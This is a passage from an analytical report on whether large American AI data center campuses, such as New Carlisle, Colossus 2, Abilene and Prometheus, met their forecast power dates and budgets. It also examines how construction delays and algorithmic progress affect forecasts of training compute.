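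Many developers don't have that option, and at least three of the seven Stargate sites will rely on gas power generated on site, according to Epoch AI. At Shackelford, Vantage has ordered more than 670 engines with 2.58 GW of combined capacity.

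## What AI campuses have delivered against promised dates and budgets

Project Jupiter and Denton are well known because they ran late, so they are poor evidence of how often campuses run late. A better test starts with a list of sites and dates published before the outcomes were known. Epoch AI published one on November 4, 2025, predicting that five American campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026.

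### Five campuses due to reach a gigawatt in 2026

The dates were Epoch AI's forecasts rather than the builders' promises, and it based them on satellite images, permits and company statements. All five campuses already had buildings standing, which should have made them easier to predict than campuses still being planned.

Epoch AI now reports IT power for each site, so its figures need converting before anyone can score the forecasts. To get facility power, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for other companies, and it uses 147 MW for each Abilene building. The results are:

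| Campus | Expected to pass 1 GW | Passed 1 GW | Facility power, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | By March 23 | 1.24 GW |
| Colossus 2 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Between April 6 and June 15 | 1.74 GW |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 (borderline) | No, and no growth projected | 0.76 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | No, projected for 2027 | 0.81 GW |
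| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | Probably around November 1 | 1.18 GW |

None of the five campuses had passed a gigawatt by the end of the predicted month. If each campus were equally likely to be early or late, independently of the others, the chance of all five being late would be about 3%. But some of the misses are partly due to corrections to Epoch AI's estimates rather than slow construction.

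New Carlisle came closest to its schedule. Eleven of its buildings, with 626 MW of IT power, were running in late December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Five more buildings brought the campus to 910 MW of IT power, or 1.09 GW of facility power, by March 23. The two-month slip appears to be real, because February images showed unfinished generators at those five buildings. Cleanview also estimated March.

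Colossus 2 had about 0.69 GW of facility power on April 6 and 1.32 GW on June 15, based on the IT power in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so it was between one and three and a half months late. xAI had projected 12 months from the start of land clearing and needed 13 to 16, still far less than New Carlisle's 25. Epoch AI had also predicted that Colossus 2 would be the largest site of 2026 by computing capacity, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By the end of November it had 1.475 million, according to Epoch AI.

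The Abilene campus exceeds a gigawatt only when at least seven of its eight buildings are open. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six, with 618 MW of IT power, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimates that they opened around November 1, because in March building 8 looked about as finished as building 3 had seven months before it opened. If that estimate is right, Abilene was about three months late.

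Nobody has confirmed that date, though. Epoch AI recorded the increase on November 1 as "buildout progress", but its log updates automatically from the estimated dates, and its latest satellite image of the site is from July. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In April, Epoch AI halved its figure for Abilene within five days of publishing it.

Fayetteville fell short mostly because the forecast overstated the campus's capacity. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts its IT power at 636 MW, which works out to 0.76 GW of facility power, or 0.89 GW with the higher multiplier, so the campus could not have reached a gigawatt without more buildings. Delay probably contributed too, because the last two buildings opened in June and the March forecast presumably assumed that they would be running by then. Two more buildings are under construction, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft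 will use them.

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, missed its promised date by the most. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, it had 471 MW of IT power at the end of August and an estimated 676 MW at the end of November. On current projections, it will pass a gigawatt of facility power in July 2027, or in January 2027 if the higher multiplier for converting IT power to facility power is correct.

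Part of that delay comes from a correction to Epoch AI's count. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed five buildings and a tent after an industry expert told it that the buildings didn't hold the 129,000 H100 chips it had assumed. That many chips would need roughly 190 MW of facility power. Adding this back would put Prometheus at about 1 GW at the end of November, six months after the predicted date. Slow delivery therefore accounts for about six months of the delay, and the smaller count accounts for the rest.

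Delivery was slow mainly because of power. Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents, which it built quickly, but it then had to wait for gas plants. In June, Epoch AI believed some of these tents were already running and estimated the site's computing capacity in mid-May at 680,000 H100-equivalents. It has since cut that estimate to 419,000.

The size of the overruns depends on the starting point. Measured from the start of land clearing, New Carlisle took about 7% longer than Epoch AI's forecast implied, Abilene 12% and Colossus 2 between 10% and 29%. These percentages make the overruns look small because much of the work was complete when Epoch AI made its forecasts. Measured from the day the forecasts were published, the wait was a third longer than predicted for Abilene and more than 50% longer for New Carlisle.

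The combined total did better than the individual sites. The five campuses should have had at least 5 GW combined by the end of July 2026, but they had about 4.2 GW. They passed 5 GW around November 1 because Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had each grown well beyond 1 GW, although two other campuses were still below 1 GW.

These results are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size could put Fayetteville above a gigawatt or New Carlisle below one.

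Dates further in the future have also slipped. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027. It now expects the campus to reach that point in the second quarter of 2028.

### Counts of late projects across the industry

Five campuses are too few to establish how often projects run late. Several companies, most of which sell data or forecasts, have tried to count late projects across the industry.

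The most quoted estimate is that 30–50% of the data center projects due to open in 2026 will be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) attributes it to Sightline Climate, an energy research firm that in February 2026 was tracking 140 such projects with 16 GW of capacity. Only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had no visible construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

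Sightline's range is oddly low given its own data. It put the typical build time at 12 to 18 months, and only ten months of 2026 remained. If the 11 GW, which was 69% of the total, hadn't started, almost all of it should have missed 2026. Sightline must have expected some very fast construction, or suspected that some developers had started without it noticing.

Sightline's figure for 2025 is more reliable because it describes the past. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due that year were late. Even so, a record of nearly 6 GW came online, and Sightline expected 2026 to beat it. Sightline knew of only nine cancellations, but some news outlets reported that developers had delayed or canceled half of the 2026 data centers.

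SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of construction sites, gave the Financial Times a similar estimate in April 2026: about 40% of the American AI data center projects due that year would miss their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). At Shackelford, for example, workers had cleared land for six of the ten buildings, but only one plot had signs of construction.

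Those were predictions, but SynMax later checked an older list against what happened. On September 8, 2025, the data company IIR Energy had listed 168 projects, with 11 GW of capacity, that should have been online by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that arrived on time, according to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*. Yet about 10 GW came online across the whole market in the same period, because projects that weren't on the list in September added another 5.3 GW. (The two parts add up to 10.8 GW, and SynMax doesn't explain the difference.)

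Since a data center usually takes more than a year to build, most of those unlisted projects must already have been under construction in September. The list therefore included a lot of capacity that would be late and left out almost as much that would open, so the two errors nearly canceled out.

The check also suggests that outsiders can often identify late projects in advance. SynMax considered the dates for 12 projects too early to be physically possible, and all but one, a small 30 MW facility, missed them. Of the 168 projects, 100 had listed dates earlier than SynMax's median forecast, and these accounted for 5.2 GW of the 5.5 GW that was late. The other 68 projects had about 3.5 GW, so less than a tenth of their capacity was late. This is a good result, but SynMax chose which list to check and was advertising its own forecasts.

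A widely cited table from Oxford's Smith School and the financial services firm Marex is much weaker evidence. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) compares expected and delivered capacity in four regional snapshots and finds that builders had delivered between 38% and 70% of the expected capacity. Marex, which trades commodities for its clients, funds the research program.

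None of the four rows compares a forecast for one period with deliveries in that same period:

- For North America, the 58% compares capacity completed in 2024 with all the capacity under construction. Since construction takes more than a year, the figure would be well below 100% even if every project were on time.
- For Europe's main markets, the 52% compares nine months of deliveries with a forecast that appears to cover the whole year. At the same pace, the full-year figure would be about 70%.
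- For Europe as a whole, the 70% seems to compare deliveries in 2024 with a forecast for 2025. In that case it shows only that the forecaster expected growth.
- For Asia, the 38% compares 2024 with the average yearly growth needed to reach a 2030 projection. With steady percentage growth, the first year should be below average, and the figure would be about 50%.

The snapshots also cover data centers of every kind, mostly from before the first gigawatt campuses.

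Atif Ansar, the first author, also gave the most pessimistic figure. He told Fierce Network in 2025 that nine out of ten data centers are late, by 34% on average. That average may cover all projects or only the late ones, but the difference is small. If it covers only the late ones, the average for all projects would still be about 31%.

The bigger problem is that the sample may not be typical. Ansar's scheduling software company, Foresight, got much of its information from private equity firms that finance data centers. Those firms have access to real schedules, which satellite images don't show, but hyperscalers that build with their own money are probably underrepresented.

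### The rebuttal and the builders' denials

In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis disputed the claim that half of the year's capacity would be late or canceled. Their main evidence was how little their own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed over the previous six months. They had revised it by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those that developers rent out.

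SemiAnalysis argued that Sightline had missed most of the real construction. By its count, the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than the 5 GW Sightline had found, excluding sites they rent from developers. It also thought many of the "late" projects had never had a realistic date. The developer Energy Abundance, for example, had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026. Its website contained little more than a contact button, and satellite images showed no work on the campus. SemiAnalysis excludes such projects from its forecast or places them in 2028 or later.

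The argument about speculative projects is convincing, and SynMax's check supports it. The small revisions are weaker evidence, because a forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong in December. A change of 1% in the total can also hide large delays at some sites if others open early. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast to investors, so it has as much reason to defend its numbers as Sightline and SynMax have to publicize theirs.

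When the Financial Times published SynMax's estimate, the builders denied being behind schedule. OpenAI said its build-out was "on schedule", and Oracle said that each site it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". SB Energy, the SoftBank-backed developer at Milam County, expected its site to be one of the fastest ever built. A month earlier, Oracle had said that Abilene "remains on schedule", according to 3DTested's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*.

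These statements could be true if the companies were using newer dates. In December 2025, Oracle moved the delivery of several OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). A site that meets its 2028 date may still be a year late for anyone who planned around the original one. Abilene's third and fourth buildings are harder to reconcile with Oracle's statement, since Epoch AI estimates that they opened in late May, about two months after the date in their permits. But permit dates aren't contractual deadlines, and Oracle may have agreed on a later date with OpenAI.

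Companies also describe campuses as complete when only some of the planned buildings are running. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that New Carlisle became "fully operational" in October 2025, although only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running.

### How the counts fit together

The main counts differ in what they measure as well as in their results:

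| Count | Sample | Baseline | Meaning of "late" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 140 projects due in 2026 | Announced dates | Expected to miss 2026 | 30–50% |
| SynMax, April 2026 | US AI projects due in 2026 | Companies' target dates | Expected to be over three months late | About 40% |
| SynMax, back-check | 168 projects due by June 2026 | Dates listed in September 2025 | Not online on time | Half of the capacity |
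| Ansar | Foresight's private data | Probably the original schedule | Any delay | 9 in 10, by 34% on average |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | All North American capacity | Their own forecast six months earlier | Change in the total | About 1% and under 5% |

Most of these results are compatible. Suppose a database lists ten campuses of equal size for 2026. Five of them open after 2026, but five others of the same size that the database missed open during the year. Half the listed projects are late, even though the total capacity opened in 2026 equals the total on the list.

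Ansar's nine in ten is also compatible with SynMax's 40%, since a project that is two weeks late counts as late for Ansar but not for SynMax. Their average delays are harder to reconcile. In SynMax's back-check, the 100 projects with suspiciously early dates slipped by an average of 192 days. If the other 68 were on time, the average delay across the whole list was at most four months, half of Ansar's eight months for a two-year project.

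The likely reason is that SynMax measured delays against the schedules as of September 2025, at most ten months before the projects were due, so it didn't count any earlier postponements. Ansar's figure probably includes them. A forecaster who reads about a campus on the day it is announced should therefore expect a longer delay than SynMax found.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree about how much construction was under way in early 2026, and different definitions can't fully explain the gap. SynMax's total is closer to SemiAnalysis's view. If 10 GW came online in the ten months to June 2026, builders must have had far more than 5 GW in progress, although SynMax covers a wider market and a period that began in 2025.

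### The latest counts

The estimates from late 2026 haven't settled the dispute. In July the energy data firm Currence reported that 30–50% of the year's capacity would probably be late, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). But Currence was almost certainly repeating Sightline's February count rather than confirming it independently. It gave the same figures of 16 GW due in 2026, 5 GW under construction and 11 GW not started, which five months of building would have changed.

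In September, Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50–60% of planned data center capacity would come online in the next two years because of delays and cancellations, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). The forecast is hard to interpret without knowing which projects the bank counted as planned. Even SemiAnalysis might agree with the forecast if it covered projects like Data City.

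Deliveries have kept growing. The property firm CBRE counted 10.9 GW of capacity in the main North American markets by mid-2026, with only 1.4% vacant (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). Its earlier figures imply about 6.9 GW at the end of 2024 and 9.4 GW a year later. These markets added roughly 1.7 GW in 2024, 2.5 GW in 2025 and 1.5 GW in the first half of 2026. The totals leave out remote campuses like Abilene because CBRE's main markets are established ones such as Northern Virginia and Atlanta.

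### Cost overruns and other reasons for higher costs

Satellites can't photograph invoices, so the evidence on costs is much thinner. No company has published both an approved budget and a final cost for a gigawatt campus. The public figures are mostly announcements that differ in what they cover, and an increase between two of them can have several causes:

later cost / earlier cost = scope × inflation × design × overrun

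Each term is a ratio. If the owner adds 20% more capacity, the scope term is 1.2. Only the last term measures how badly the planners misjudged the project they originally approved.

Construction costs have risen moderately. According to Tolomia, the consultancy Turner & Townsend found that the cost per watt of an ordinary air-cooled data center rose by 5.5% in 2025. The property firm JLL forecast a 6% rise in average construction costs for 2026. But about a fifth of the builders that Turner & Townsend surveyed reported that bids had risen by more than 15%. Transformers cost 77% more than in 2019, but another increase of 20–30% would add only tens of millions of dollars to the cost of a large campus.

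Changes in design have mattered more than rising prices. According to ConstructConnect, which tracks building projects, the average cost of an American data center rose 80%, from $534 per square foot in the year to November 2024 to $960 a year later. Prices can't have risen that fast if the cost per watt rose by only 5.5%. Developers are probably fitting far more power and cooling into each square foot. A building for densely packed AI chips can cost $20 million per megawatt, compared with $10–12 million for a standard one.

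The most dramatic increase was at the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, where the cost rose from $7 billion to $16 billion, a factor of 2.29. Even after adjusting for 15% inflation, the factor is 2.0. A switch from a standard design to a dense one could explain most of that increase, but it would be strange for Related Digital to have priced a standard building for Oracle, which rents out AI chips.

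More likely, the two figures cover different things. The $16 billion is a financing package, which may include interest, fees and reserves, while the $7 billion may have covered only part of the project. Cleanview estimates that a powered shell, meaning the buildings and power without the computing equipment, costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. If the campus will have about a gigawatt of capacity, $7 billion was too low even for the shell, so the original estimate was either incomplete or badly wrong. The increase would be a true overrun only if the estimate was wrong.

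The projected cost of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana rose by 26% because the projected campus became 26% larger. In early November 2026, Epoch AI projected 1,632 MW of IT power there by 2028, which would cost about $62 billion at Epoch's standard rate. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projected 2,064 MW and $78.2 billion by late 2029. The later completion date isn't necessarily a delay, since a bigger campus takes longer to build.

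Cost figures can differ even more because of what they include. DataCenterNews describes Amazon's campus at New Carlisle as an $11 billion project, while Epoch AI estimates its current cost at $39.3 billion, presumably mainly because Epoch AI includes the chips. Epoch AI's rate for construction alone gives about $12.4 billion, which is close to Amazon's number.

On-site power also makes comparisons harder. Crusoe's cost of $19.2 billion per gigawatt, which includes gas plants but not chips, is $8–10 billion more than Cleanview's figure for a typical shell. Catherine Hunt Ryan estimates the gas plants at a little over $2 billion, which is only about a quarter of the gap. Liquid cooling and dense electrical equipment could explain much of the rest, as could expensive construction methods. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's habit of failing and trying again had "definitely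 not been cheap".

The two figures may also measure power differently. If Crusoe's figure is for IT power, it comes to about $13.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power, and most of the gap disappears.

The size of Abilene's estimated cost overrun also depends on the unit used. In May 2025 its backers planned to spend $15 billion on the eight buildings. At $19.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the campus would cost $15.8 billion, 5% more than planned. At $19.2 billion per gigawatt of facility power, it would cost $22.6 billion, 51% more than planned. The lower figure seems more plausible because the original plan already came to $18.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

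## What construction delays do to forecasts of training compute

Campuses tend to open late, so some forecasts need later dates, but others already include the delays.

### Forecasts from announcements and forecasts from trends

An announcement-based forecast adds up the sites companies plan to build, using the dates they have given. If those dates are too early, so is the forecast. A trend-based forecast extends a curve fitted to the capacity companies have already delivered. The curve includes each site from the date it opened rather than the date its builder promised, so extending it assumes that future delays will be about as long as past ones.

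Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. It fitted this trend to only about ten past records and left out future sites. When Epoch AI varied the data at random to reflect likely errors, 90% of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. Epoch AI has since cut its estimates for Meta's Prometheus campus, which supplied two of the past records. Dropping both records would raise the growth rate only slightly, to about 3.5-fold a year.

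The line, published in June 2026, has been fairly accurate so far. Extending it to the end of November gives a record of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, close to Colossus 2's actual 1.475 million. But Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast for that site was just as close, so this case doesn't favor either method.

Epoch AI's trend and its list of sites under construction give different forecasts for 2027. Epoch AI concluded from the list that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The trend gives 3.8 million H100-equivalents for October 1, 2027, while the largest site on the list at that date is Google DeepMind's Goodnight, with 2 million. The list is probably the better guide for dates this close, because a site that large usually takes more than a year to build and Epoch AI believes it has found most of the candidates. It expects the largest site to be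 back on trend around the start of 2028, but this depends on two unfinished campuses, and either could be late.

Company plans can also fall below the trend, so forecasters can't assume that announcements always give the higher number. OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. It grew threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and at that rate it would reach 17 GW in 2027.

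### How to discount a list of plans

*Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), by Brandsaas, Garcia and three other Federal Reserve Board economists, bases its estimates on building plans but corrects for developers' optimism. It uses records of American data center projects from 2003 to September 2025. Developers abandoned a third of past projects during planning. The rest took an average of 11 months to get from plan to construction and another 9 months to build. Projects worth more than $250 million took an average of 20 months to build.

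The economists applied these figures to every project that developers were planning or building in September 2025. The planned projects alone were worth more than $1 trillion. In a thousand simulations, annual investment in data centers rose from about $180 billion at the end of 2025 to an average of $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with a 5th percentile of about $240 billion and a 95th of about $450 billion. Most of the spread came from whether a few giant projects, such as Stargate, survived.

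These durations run from actual start to actual completion, so they already include ordinary delays. Adding the 34% average delay that Atif Ansar reported for data centers would count those delays twice. A forecaster could still add time if gigawatt campuses are harder to build than past projects. The sample included only 48 large projects with known building times, and the average large project was worth $0.7 billion, a small fraction of the cost of a gigawatt campus.

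The method works best about a year ahead, because most of the projects that will be under construction by then are already on the list. Later investment depends on plans that nobody has made yet. Brandsaas and colleagues estimated that investment at the end of 2027 would be about $360 billion a year if new plans fell to a quarter of their recent level, and $930 billion if they doubled.

*Data center power* (McDonald, 2026) discounted announcements more heavily. McDonald is an analyst at Janus Henderson, an asset manager that invests in the sector. He tracked 259 American projects with 157 GW of announced power capacity. After weighting each project by its chance of getting power, he expected 112 GW (71%), which is close to the two-thirds survival rate in the Federal Reserve data. He expected only 85 GW (54%) to arrive by 2030. The other 27 GW is presumably capacity that he expects to be late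 rather than canceled.

McDonald also predicted that deliveries would peak at 25 GW in 2027 and fall to about 15 GW in 2028. At least part of the fall probably comes from his method. His list dates from January 2026, and a large project in the Federal Reserve data took almost three years from plan to completion. Many of the sites that will open in 2029 and 2030 were therefore missing from his list.

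Forecasts of AI capabilities are rarely based on lists of data center campuses. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a scenario of AI progress through 2027, drew on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The main evidence was an estimate of how fast AI research at Anthropic is moving. If construction delays slowed that research, the estimate already reflects the slowdown.

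| Forecast | Based on | Includes past delays? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, record for one site | Sites already running | Yes |
| Epoch AI, list of future sites | Satellite images, permits and company statements | Partly |
| OpenAI's capacity plan | Company targets | Unknown |
| McDonald | Announced projects, weighted by their chance of getting power | Partly |
| Brandsaas and colleagues | Building plans, with past abandonment rates and durations | Yes |
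| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Trends, war games and expert feedback | Mostly |
| Lifland and colleagues | Estimated speed of AI research | Yes, indirectly |

### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose builders plan for the record to double every seven months, but every record-setting site opens *s* months late. At any given date, the largest site then has less computing capacity than planned by a factor of

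2^(*s* / 7)

A 3-month delay reduces the compute available on a given date by a factor of about 1.3, a 6-month delay by 1.8 and a 12-month delay by 3.3. The delay shifts the whole curve later without changing the growth rate, so ten years on, the largest site would still be behind by only the length of the original delay.

Delays can also flatten the curve. If every planned interval takes 34% longer, including the wait before each new campus starts, the doubling time rises from 7 months to about 9.4 months (7 × 1.34). The record then grows 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, and falls another three months behind the plan every year.

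| Delay | Shortfall after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every site 3 months late | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 7 months |
| Every site 6 months late | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 7 months |
| Every site 12 months late | 3.3 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Every interval 34% longer | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 9.4 months |

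An average construction delay of 34% could either lower a forecast of training compute by a constant factor or slow the forecast growth. If companies start every campus on schedule but each takes 32 months instead of 24, every campus is eight months late, and the record for training compute is 2.2 times lower than planned but still doubles every seven months. The doubling time rises only if late campuses hold up the start of later ones, for example because both need the same crews, or if delays get longer as campuses grow. A doubling time of 9.4 months, 34% longer than seven, would be hard to detect because past data are consistent with anything from five to ten months.

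These calculations assume that a late site opens with the capacity and chips its owner planned. The owner can use the delay to install newer chips, but only if it hasn't already bought the planned ones. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. Computing has doubled faster, every seven months, because each watt now produces more of it. If a site opened a year late but had chips a year newer than planned, the shortfall would be about 2.3 times instead of 3.3 times.

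The calculations also assume that every contender for the record is late, but when one site is late, others may fill the gap, as New Carlisle and Colossus 2 did when Prometheus fell behind in 2026.

### How a forecaster can count delays twice

If past record-setting data centers opened six months late on average, planned capacity was always 1.8 times delivered capacity. A forecast that extends the trend in delivered capacity already includes that delay, so subtracting another six months would make it too low by a factor of 1.8.

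A trend-based forecast needs a correction only if delays are changing. If the average delay rose from six months to nine over the next two years, capacity forecast for 24 months from now would arrive after 27 months. The forecast for the two-year mark would be too high by a factor of about 1.3, and the doubling time over that period would be 7.9 months. If builders reduced their delays, the forecast would be too low.

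Waiting lists for turbines and local opposition to new campuses are reasons to expect longer delays, while new transformer factories and more experienced builders are reasons to expect shorter ones. Such reasons justify adjusting a forecast based on the trend only if they are new, because the trend already includes the effects of older ones. For example, a transformer shortage that was already as bad in 2025 slowed the sites that make up the trend.

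### From a late campus to a late model

The amount of computing a training run gets is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

where utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. A late campus reduces the number of chips available, but a lab has several ways to make up for it.

If a building is late, the lab can send the chips to another site, so the delay may change only where they run. This works best for a hyperscaler with many sites. A lab that rents most of its capacity has fewer options, particularly because only 1.4% of the capacity in the main North American markets was vacant in mid-2026. Much of that vacant space probably can't cool racks that use more than 100 kilowatts each.

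The lab can also spread a training run over several sites, so the largest single site isn't a hard limit on the largest training run. Epoch AI notes that multi-site training is still uncommon and that companies have demonstrated it only for runs below the largest size. The sites need very fast connections because they exchange large amounts of data during training. The largest run may also be smaller than the largest site could support, because a company may divide a campus between several jobs.

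The leading labs don't depend on a single campus for the rest of their work. In Epoch AI's June list, Anthropic was the only user of four sites due to have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in total by September 2026. That total included 0.3 million due to be added that month at Amazon's Madison site. A delay there would have left Anthropic with about a sixth less capacity than planned across the four sites, but it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic's research.

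A lab can protect its largest training run from construction delays by moving compute from other work. Most of a lab's chips are used for such work, including smaller experiments and answering users' requests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a lab uses 64% of its compute for research on more capable models and 19% to serve customers. These figures are illustrative, not data from a company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish such figures and includes a snapshot of its own.

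When compute is short, labs can keep their training runs growing for a while by giving them a larger share of it. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one to two years this way. The largest run's share would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year, so a lab that started at 20% would reach 45% after one year and need slightly more than all of its compute after two.

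Serving users also brings in the revenue that pays for new campuses, so serving fewer of them is expensive. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If so, labs with a late campus will probably cut back on experiments or turn away customers before they shrink their most important training run.

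Finally, the lab can extend the training run. With half the planned chips, a three-month run takes six months. The model then has the same training compute but arrives only three months late, even if the missing half of the campus opens a year late.

### Do larger projects take longer?

In its essay, Epoch AI predicts that growth in training compute will slow even if every builder keeps to its schedule. It defines lead time as the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model. Renting a few thousand chips adds almost no lead time, while buying tens of thousands adds about six months. A new data center takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. If a lab wanted $300 billion of compute, somebody would probably have to build a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. From these estimates, Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold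 increase in compute adds about a year of lead time.

Investors don't want to spend a trillion dollars before they know whether the last $100 billion paid off. Epoch AI expects them to increase their investment in steps and check the returns after each one. Longer lead times make them wait longer between steps.

If OpenAI's compute, then worth about $15 billion, kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would push this to around 2035. This five-year delay depends heavily on the assumption that companies wait, so that longer lead times also postpone the start of later projects and the delays accumulate. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, or 1.8 factors of ten. At one extra year per factor of ten, the last project's lead time would be only 1.8 years longer than today's. If companies kept starting projects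 on the old schedule, the trillion-dollar cluster would therefore arrive around 2032.

So far, companies have overlapped their projects. Meta began Hyperion before it had finished Prometheus, and Oracle agreed to lease Project Jupiter while Abilene was still under construction. The accumulated delay of five years therefore looks too pessimistic, although investors could become more cautious as the sums grow.

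The Federal Reserve data also suggest a smaller effect. Brandsaas and colleagues estimated the average building time in months as

19.15 + 2.15 × ln(*V*)

where *V* is the project's value in billions of dollars. A tenfold increase in value adds about five months, less than half of Epoch AI's year. The formula gives about 26 months for a $30 billion campus, which is close to the 25 months that New Carlisle needed to pass a gigawatt. It covers only construction, however, and leaves out the time to plan the project, make the chips and train the model.

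Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect might be half as large as it estimated. Colossus 1 took only 122 days to build, developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and better forecasts of AI revenue would let investors commit without waiting. Longer lead times would slow the growth of training compute rather than just delay it by a fixed amount, so they would be one of the few good reasons to lower a trend-based forecast.

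### Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress

Construction delays matter less if better models don't need much more training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

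Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credits better algorithms for much of the recent improvement. They can make a model more capable with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

In Kaplan's data, three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Radar Digital attributes the gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good answers. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but the 10^26 figure includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

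A training run of 10^26 operations is small for a modern campus. New Carlisle's 818,000 H100-equivalents could do it in less than five days, based on Epoch AI's figures of 10^15 operations per second for an H100 and 30% utilization. A six-month delay to part of the campus would hardly have affected the final training of most 2026 Claude models, although it could have affected the experiments behind them.

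A late campus can directly delay larger models, however. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the most capable ones may have used more compute. He guessed that Anthropic's next large model would need about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Training it would occupy all of New Carlisle for about 71 days, and a lab with half as many chips would need another ten weeks.

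Kaplan's figures also raise doubts about outside estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2026 figure could still be right, since other companies may have trained larger models. If outsiders overestimated every model by the same factor, the estimated growth rate of fivefold a year would still be correct, just as a uniform delay doesn't change the growth rate of the record. But if the overestimates have grown as companies publish less, training compute has grown more slowly than fivefold a year.

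### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Researchers find better algorithms partly by trying ideas on real models, which takes many chips. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In the example from Larsen and Dean, research on more capable models uses more than three times as much compute as serving customers. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of compute would lead to fewer or smaller experiments, and therefore fewer discoveries.

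A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *c* be the share of AI progress that comes from growth in training compute, with the rest coming from algorithms. Suppose delays make every increase in compute take 34% longer. If algorithmic progress doesn't need compute, the new pace of progress, as a fraction of the old one, is

*c* / 1.34 + (1 − *c*)

If compute and algorithms each provide half of the progress, overall progress slows by 13%, and a milestone that was two years away takes about 27.5 months. If algorithms provide three-quarters, it takes less than 26 months. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the milestone takes 32 months in both cases.

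Even given Kaplan's finding that algorithms dominate, a late campus has a small effect only if researchers can keep finding better algorithms with less compute than they had planned for. Having less compute would probably slow them somewhat, but less than proportionally, since they can drop their least promising experiments first. AI systems that choose experiments better could also reduce the need for compute.

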